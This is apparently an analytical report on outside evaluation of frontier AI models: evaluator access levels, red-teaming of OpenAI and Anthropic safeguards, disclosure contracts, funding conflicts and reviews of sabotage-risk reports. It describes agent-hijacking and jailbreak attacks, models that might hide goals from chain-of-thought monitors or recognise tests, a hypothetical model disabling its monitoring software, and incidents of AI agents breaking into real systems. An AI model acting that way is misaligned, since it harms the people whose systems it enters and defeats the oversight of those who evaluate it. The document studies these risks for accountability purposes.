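| Output probabilities | How likely a rare answer is, without drawing a huge number of samples |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has backdoors or abilities that prompts don't bring out |
| Chain of thought | Whether a low score comes from inability, refusal or deliberate failure |
| The developer's own results | Whether the company already has evidence that contradicts the outside findings |
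| Training data | What dangerous material the model learned from, and whether it had seen the test |
| Staff | Whether the company does what its documents describe |
| Time | Whether a failed attempt would have worked with a better approach |

Charnock and colleagues sort model access by how much of the model's internals the evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Access to a helpful-only model still counts as black-box, because the evaluator sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and control all the internals, including how the model learns during fine-tuning.

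White-box methods have been most useful for finding harmful behaviour in models with public weights. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

The information evaluators receive can vary just as much, from full internal test reports to a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI once told METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't learn from it how OpenAI had run its tests or how close the results were. Developers guard training data most closely. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than basic information about it, such as which subjects the developer had excluded.

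Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, meant to match different readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. AL1 is black-box access with basic information. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's methods, and AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 today.

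### The 2025 safeguard tests

Two projects from 2025 show what deeper access can produce, and one of them makes a good test of the taxonomy.

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team got early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws. The team first thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it found a way to combine them with a method for hijacking the AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

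UK AISI's project was longer. Its team began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitor models and have particular protections switched off to test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations in response to the testers' findings.

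UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI judged the whole system substantially stronger by the end. Finding an attack that worked everywhere then required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, so some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach.

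The project doesn't fit any one of the three access levels. Helpful-only models and switchable protections belong to AL1. Reading the monitors' reasoning is closer to the filter responses in AL2, but OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning or output probabilities, which AL2 also requires, or any information about training data, some of which is required even at AL1. The project lasted at least two months, which meets the AL3 standard for time. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may give different levels of access in each category, so a single label is best treated as shorthand. For this project, it would hide both the generous schedule and the lack of access to the model's internals.

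The taxonomy also has no category for the weekly meetings, which OpenAI considered central to the work. Charnock and colleagues write that no developer appears to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. That is hard to reconcile with this project, though their paper is about tests of dangerous capabilities and UK AISI was testing safeguards.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar access to the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Testers received versions of the models from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could judge how close each attempt had come to succeeding. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch the flaw.

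The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra in 2026 had less help than UK AISI because they didn't see OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. This may partly explain why UK AISI reported many findings and the firms reported none that met OpenAI's criteria, although the safeguards had also improved between the two tests.

### How long they get

Published testing periods are usually far shorter than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report from Anthropic's system cards that in 2025 outside evaluators had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, SecureBio had four days with Astra and Apollo had three. If 20 business days is the minimum, these tests don't meet even the lowest access level, however good the model access was.

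In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build special software for the model or repeat a run that broke. For example, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026, because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, according to the system card passage that miclchen quotes. Declining to give an assessment, or adding a caveat as Apollo did with its Astra results, is more useful to readers than a confident verdict after three days.

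A longer period can mean testing a model that the developer is still changing. Evaluators who start 20 business days before release may test a version that differs a lot from the final one. ARC had this problem with GPT-4. Developers may also change safeguards after evaluators have tested them. UK AISI's expert red teamers needed only six hours to develop their universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration issue, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

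According to OpenAI's own outside red-teaming campaigns, the launch configuration blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that UK AISI, which it calls a trusted evaluator, couldn't test that configuration properly. This objection is only about verification, and OpenAI's protections may well have worked.

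Spreading the tests out over time is one way to avoid this trade-off. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training first beats the previous best, and again after release whenever the developer adds tools, allows fine-tuning or otherwise changes the model significantly. Evaluators would then know the model well before getting the final version, and could use the last few days to check what had changed.

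### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to limit access, starting with the risk of theft. Researchers have shown that output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct more. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Leaks can endanger the public as well as the company, because a list of weaknesses in a filter for dangerous biological content would help anyone trying to get past it.

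Dangerous models can also cause harm from inside an evaluator's systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models running without hacking safeguards had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces the incidents to a misconfigured third-party test environment that let the models reach the internet.

Giving outsiders access also takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, build the special versions of the model and answer questions, usually in the busy weeks before a launch.

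Charnock and colleagues think that existing methods can deal with most of these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through a controlled interface. Evaluators could then fine-tune the model or inspect parts of its internal activity without being able to copy it. Other industries protect documents with secure reading rooms, escorted visits and background checks. Accounts can expire automatically and log every file a visitor opens. Standard terms and a dedicated contact would reduce the burden on staff.

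More ambitious tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where two parties can combine data without showing it to each other, still require all parties to be online at once. Cryptographic proofs can confirm a claim about a model without revealing the model, but they are not yet efficient enough to use reliably at this scale. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on confidential evaluation methods (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

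A controlled interface protects the weights, but it doesn't stop someone from misusing the model. Someone who stole the password to a helpful-only model could ask it for help with an attack without any access to its internals. For this risk, the depth of access matters less than who holds the credentials and how well they protect them.

### METR's security record

METR has published more about its protections than most evaluators. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels of confidentiality and gave each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff used even in private conversation. Only researchers evaluating a model could run it or see its outputs. Staff logged in with physical security keys or similar devices, mostly from approved computers, and new recruits practised deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which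 covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over months.

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A bug in the app silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got in and obtained an agent's access key by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model use, which the developer had been providing to METR for free.

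The key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and a lot of error messages. It also had no bill to pay and could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Developers could help with this last problem by adding limits and alerts to the keys they hand out.

The second incident came closer to what developers fear. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search its systems for flaws. During the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some outputs from restricted models had ended up in it.

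An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data. METR had taken the site's query function offline when it first heard about the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

Neither incident exposed a model's weights, which METR doesn't need to hold when it works through a developer's interface. The incidents are therefore a weak argument against letting evaluators see more of a model's internals under the developer's control. There is a stronger case for care with keys to helpful-only models. METR guards those keys more closely than the key it lost, but the March attacker went unnoticed for weeks.

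METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Before publishing its account of the incidents, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made some minor wording changes in response.

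## What the contracts say about secrecy, publication and pay

Outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI shows them anything that isn't public. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of these agreements in an appendix to its post on external testing. The excerpts show in some detail what testers give up in return for access.

### OpenAI's clauses

The clauses seem to come from at least two contracts, because the tester is the "Supplier" in some and the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in others. OpenAI describes them as illustrative, so a particular tester may have negotiated different terms.

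The Supplier terms treat the tester's own work product as confidential information, which presumably includes its scores, its transcripts and any jailbreak it discovers. The tester must keep this material in strict confidence and may use it only for its work for OpenAI. Another clause gives the tester a limited right to publish. It can use its findings for research or teaching if the use isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. A firm that sells security tests couldn't rely on this clause to build its findings into a product.

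Outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, as is anything a tester discovers by using them. This restriction applies only if the model is still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds a flaw in June and OpenAI releases the model in July, the restriction no longer applies in August, though the tester still needs written approval.

However, the definition of an unreleased model includes unreleased versions and snapshots of a model. Developers don't release helpful-only versions to the public, so the restriction on publishing results from those versions continues after launch. On these terms, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's permission to report what the helpful-only version of Astra did, even after Astra was on sale.

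The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so a tester needs OpenAI's permission to warn readers that OpenAI could veto its report. METR has included such warnings in reports that OpenAI approved. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and disclose potential conflicts of interest. The confidentiality clause makes it hard to fully disclose a conflict that the contract creates.

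The Researcher terms are looser. A tester can include results from a publicly available version in noncommercial research without asking OpenAI. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets.

### A failure in a model that never ships

A tester might find that an unreleased model regularly disables the software meant to monitor it, and OpenAI might then abandon the model or keep it for internal use only.

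The tester can report the finding to OpenAI immediately, because that is its job. It can't tell the public without written approval, and waiting for the launch won't help, because the model will still be unreleased whenever the tester tries to publish. It also can't tell another developer training a model in a similar way, or another evaluator about to test one. Even a vague public warning that something went wrong seems to need approval, because the finding is confidential.

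The contracts also restrict what testers can tell a government. The Researcher terms allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the tester must try to limit them, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception wouldn't cover a tester who went to a regulator voluntarily, and no other published clause does. The full contracts may contain other exceptions, and a whistleblower law might protect the tester whatever the contract says.

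A tester on the Researcher terms could describe the failure two years later. OpenAI might still argue that some details were trade secrets, particularly if they revealed how it had trained the model. The published Supplier clauses have no time limit. Two years is a long time in this field; OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after METR reported on its predecessor, Sol.

If OpenAI later released a model with the same flaw, a tester on the Researcher terms could avoid the wait. They could repeat the test on the public version and publish the results without approval, though customers would already be using the model by then.

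Some newer terms deal with this case. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. News of a serious failure would therefore reach people beyond the company's managers, but no one outside OpenAI's own structure.

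### What the reviews have removed

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that seems narrower. Reviewers were to check for confidential material and intellectual property, but not to approve METR's conclusions about safety.

METR described this understanding in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and repeated it almost word for word in the June 2026 report on Sol. In both reports, METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

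METR has also described what it removed from its August 2025 report on GPT-5. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before it published. Sato wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

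These redactions are mild, but the checklist, a set of questions METR put to OpenAI about the model, was part of the evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. Readers of a summary can't see exactly how OpenAI qualified its answers, and qualifications could matter a lot for a statement like the one about contradictory evidence.

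### The talks over editorial control

Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private talks, and had still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one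 person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

Reuters also saw a contract of the kind the companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This is consistent with OpenAI's published clauses, and Reuters notes that technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with.

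Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. It has since made this part of a tiered system in which new evaluators need approval to publish and METR doesn't, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

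OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This seems to conflict with the Supplier terms, which require written approval before any publication, and with METR's note four months earlier that OpenAI had required approval of its post. OpenAI may have meant only the new embedded arrangements, or it may have been describing how it uses its approval right, which METR's experience suggests it has used lightly. An evaluator with an unwelcome finding would still have to worry that OpenAI could withhold approval.

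A promise to redact only trade secrets leaves room for dispute, because a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. The estimate depended partly on how long OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before releasing them. METR assumed 60 days and calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It settled on a more cautious upper bound of 20 hours, which it considered too low to enable the kinds of catastrophe it was assessing.

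OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that increased METR's confidence in the 20-hour bound. Readers can't check this because they don't know what OpenAI told METR. Knowing how far a company is ahead of its own public products is valuable to competitors, and it is also one of the main things an outsider needs to judge the danger. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November, which at least rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

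### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI pays assessors directly, gives them credits for using its models, or does both. The credits matter because thorough tests use many tokens.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These gifts are valuable; model use on a key stolen from METR came to $600,000.

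In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

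Turning down the tokens would make METR more independent but could make its tests worse. Transluce has made a similar compromise in its work with OpenAI. It takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks.

Evaluators that don't charge developers get much of their money from philanthropy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that donations have helped but are too small and unpredictable to support the whole field.

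Donors can also have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, are tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between the two. He writes that many of them grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given a lot to AI safety. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

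Some of OpenAI's harshest critics used to work there, so a former job at the company doesn't show that someone will go easy on it. The field would also be difficult to staff without former employees of AI companies. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, said that people with the right expertise will probably have dealt with the companies during their careers. Money from a donor with a stake in an AI company seems the more serious problem, because an evaluator could avoid it without losing any expertise. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that AEF-1 lets donors hold such stakes without disclosing them.

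Commercial evaluators can have a more direct conflict of interest, as Accenture does through its joint business group with Anthropic. NPR reported that the press releases announcing Accenture's evaluation work didn't mention that group. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers of the most advanced models, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

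Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. They propose that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that these amounts are in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. The $10 million contribution would equal the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

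A fund like this would address pay and much of the selection problem. It wouldn't give an assessor access if a developer refused to cooperate. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this and propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund would have little power to punish the companies that finance it, so the sanctions would probably need legal force.

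### The next invitation

An evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access. If a developer stops inviting it, it can only test models after their release, and it loses the knowledge that comes from seeing successive models. This risk can influence an evaluator even if the developer makes no threats. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know "explicitly or implicitly" that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

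METR and Redwood Research said this affected their August 2026 report on their investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They worried that a bad experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this risk had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

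This is more editing than METR reported for its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol, when it made no changes to tone. Feedback can improve a report, and clarifying the structure doesn't concede anything to the developer. Changes to emphasis are more sensitive because many readers will only see the summary. Outsiders can't tell without the earlier drafts whether the changes improved the report or only softened it. However, the evaluator described the pressure publicly, so it is unlikely to have wanted to hide it.

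The evidence of this kind of bias is better in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie cite empirical work showing that auditors who depend on a client tend to reach conclusions that suit its management. AI evaluators differ from auditors in some ways, and METR, for example, takes no fee. But they depend more on the client's goodwill, because developers rarely have to give them access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

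Employees who talk to evaluators may also have reasons to be careful. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni disputed that and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in mid-November. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and evaluators often depend on what those colleagues are willing to tell them.

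OpenAI's main safeguard against bias is its rule that no payment depends on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also rules out any "other reward" that depends on them, which in principle includes a promise of future work. But the prospect of future work can influence an evaluator without a promise, and a developer can always give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this kind of pressure, and that its employment check also misses pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from a company while testing its model, and who worries that he would lose both the job and the next evaluation if he wrote a harsh report.

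The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. An evaluator that played down a problem would then risk another reporting it. Dropping a critic would also look worse if the others stayed and could comment. This works less well if the evaluators all want the same company to invite them back, or if each sees a different part of the evidence and can't check the others' work.

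Disclosing redactions helps readers most when the evaluator explains what kind of material is missing and whether it affected the conclusions, as Sato did for GPT-5. But disclosure covers only what the developer asked to have removed. It doesn't show whether an evaluator chose softer wording in its first draft because it hoped to be invited back.

### Researchers without a contract

Researchers can avoid all of these terms by testing a public model without the developer's involvement, as METR did with DeepSeek. They then have no contractual duty to the developer to keep their findings secret, and they choose when to publish. But unless the developer has published the model's weights, they have to work with the filters on and without a helpful-only version or inside information.

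Ordinary users must accept a developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the accounts of those who break them. This is a particular problem for safeguard tests, because a researcher checking whether a biology filter works sends much the same requests as someone who wants a weapon. OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI's tests in 2025, but an independent researcher who tried the same attacks would probably lose the account before finishing. The risk of legal action could also discourage researchers, even if no developer ever sued.

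Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. A developer could promise this protection, or a law could provide it. Princeton CITP reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protections for third-party evaluators, though the workshop's recommendations don't bind any developer. CITP considers these evaluators' work crucial because they are independent of company interests.

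A useful safe harbour would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because researchers can't test a model without an account. It would also need a way to tell researchers from attackers posing as them. Registering participants in advance would help, but if the developer ran the register, it would again be choosing who could test its models.

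## Outside reviews of risk reports and inquiries into incidents

After an outside test, the developer decides how the result fits into its own argument that the model is safe enough. Since 2025, some developers have also let outsiders review that argument. The reviewers receive the developer's claim and the evidence for it, often including passages the public won't see. They ask questions, then say whether the evidence supports the claim.

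### The gpt-oss review

The 2025 methodology review of gpt-oss was an early and narrow example. OpenAI asked outsiders to check its harmful fine-tuning of the model because few of them could have repeated it. The fine-tuning tested whether a malicious actor could bring gpt-oss up to what OpenAI's safety policy defines as "High" capability in biology or hacking.

METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of another model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI wanted only recommendations on drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, and only ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

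METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA could determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

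OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight in its table because it considered OpenAI to have only partly addressed a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first answered that it used a "holistic process". It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but couldn't check what OpenAI concluded from the measurements. When METR published its summary, OpenAI also had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and final papers on this subject.

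### Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They made the full argument as practice for possible later duties under Anthropic's safety policy.

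They also made the general claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft on 20 August, with its proposed redactions marked. Anthropic also shared a critique by one of its teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff on a shared channel and ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of the model.

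METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide an ability. Another was that it hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why. METR asked it to show the answers to its employees, and asked to interview some who hadn't seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed to the interviews, but METR had completed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

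METR followed up on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

Anthropic first answered the question about training pressure by saying that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its argument in the report. The pressure mattered because Anthropic relied on the model's reasoning to look for bad motives, and a model that is penalised for what it writes may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. An outsider with access only to the model would have struggled to discover how Anthropic had trained it.

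METR couldn't check everything it was told. For example, it had no direct way to verify the computing estimates, and it relied on Anthropic's statement that there had been no relevant whistleblowing reports.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the final version were new, and Anthropic had resolved some of the earlier ones in conversation or in writing.

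The most important remaining disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would need a strategy to hide a dangerous goal and couldn't devise one without writing it down. METR thought the model might naturally leave the goal out of what it wrote, or might have learned to do so in training. For similar reasons, METR thought the model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data.

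METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had given little cause for concern. The first reason weakens as models become more capable.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, which covered matters like how it filtered training data and how its models differed. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Readers could not have judged this themselves without seeing the redacted passages. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

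### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

In 2026, Anthropic began publishing risk reports regularly. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) describes the company's plan to issue one every three to six months and to "work towards" comprehensive, public outside review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

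METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic had claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of this ability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey couldn't support such a strong claim.

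The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

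METR also objected that ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out the danger Anthropic was worried about. A model could still speed up the research dramatically by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR wrote in its 8 May summary that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model in February. The more useful finding is that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk was very low, which readers would miss if they learned only that METR agreed.

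METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as Anthropic had written it and the other covering the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended reading the first, which keeps the mistake about the missing answer on record. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared.

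### The autumn 2026 reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On 20 October METR published a review of that part of the report, and on 5 November it published a review of the part on automated research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized METR's position that autumn as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low, much as it had in May.

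Each of these reviews covers a single section, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the report. METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has separately reviewed an Anthropic risk report for that kind of risk.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff also assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A German version of their report appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, along with forecasts for future models, and interviewed Anthropic staff. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to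 rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

In the 2025 pilot, METR saw less evidence, and Anthropic withheld little of it from readers. By autumn 2026, METR saw much more, but readers could check a smaller share of what it relied on. This trend will probably continue as access gets deeper and more of the evidence counts as a trade secret.

### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gathered the evidence and judged the risks itself instead of reviewing a developer's argument.

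Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of February and March, and to those models' raw chains of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about how its staff used AI and how it monitored its agents. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

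Until a company had approved the disclosure of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report took part and then withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, so the report could make the industry look better than it is. However, METR might not have persuaded four competitors to take part without this option.

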